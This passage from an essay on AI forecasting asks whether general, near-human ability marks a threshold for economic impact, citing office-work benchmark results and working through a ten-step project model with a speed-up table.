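Tests of office work give similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65 per cent on average. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The leading models are uneven even in technical subjects. Lee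 reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored below Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, which is also a higher standard than near-human ability. He finds that the model is still much worse than people at parts of many tasks, though simple errors are no longer the main reason.

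This record weakens the link between near-human ability and solving problems that people cannot. AI solved some of these problems while it was still worse than people at much ordinary work, so other solutions could arrive over many years, in one field after another. However, these superhuman results have had little effect outside mathematics so far, and the large effects might still require more general ability.

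### Doing the remaining steps

General ability could matter because most useful projects need many kinds of work, and a generally able AI could do the steps that a narrower AI would leave to people. Suppose a project has ten successive steps that each take a person a month, and AI completes the steps it can do a hundred times as fast. An AI that can do nine of them cuts the project from ten months to about one, because a person still has to do the tenth, while an AI that can do all ten cuts it to about three days.

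| Steps AI can do | Time for the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 months | 1 |
| 5 | 5.05 months | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1.09 months | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 months | 100 |

Learning to do the tenth step speeds up the project more than learning the first nine did. This is the best reason to expect a threshold at *general* ability. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly suggests that AI could improve abruptly when the last missing piece is in place.

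But the threshold could be above near-human ability. If the steps require a chemist, a statistician and a patent lawyer, a system with a typical person's skill in each field would fail, because it would need expert skill at every step. And if one of the ten steps is a month-long experiment, the speed-up stays at 9.2 however capable the AI becomes. The sharpest jumps should therefore come in work that people do entirely on computers.

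The last step saves only about a month, the same as each of the others, so a patient waiting for one drug gains no more from it than from the step before. The hundredfold speed-up matters most to organisations that run one project after another and can use each result in the next.

Whether these jumps add up to a sudden change in the whole economy depends on how similar the missing abilities are. Suppose a thousand kinds of project each need a different ability, and AI gains these abilities steadily over ten years. About a hundred kinds would then speed up each year, and total output would rise fairly smoothly. If nearly all of them need the same missing ability, they could speed up together. That ability could plausibly be judgement. Today's models choose research directions badly, and a company needs similar judgement to decide which drug to test or which product to build. A large improvement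 in judgement might then let AI complete many kinds of project within a year or two, whatever its average ability was at the time.
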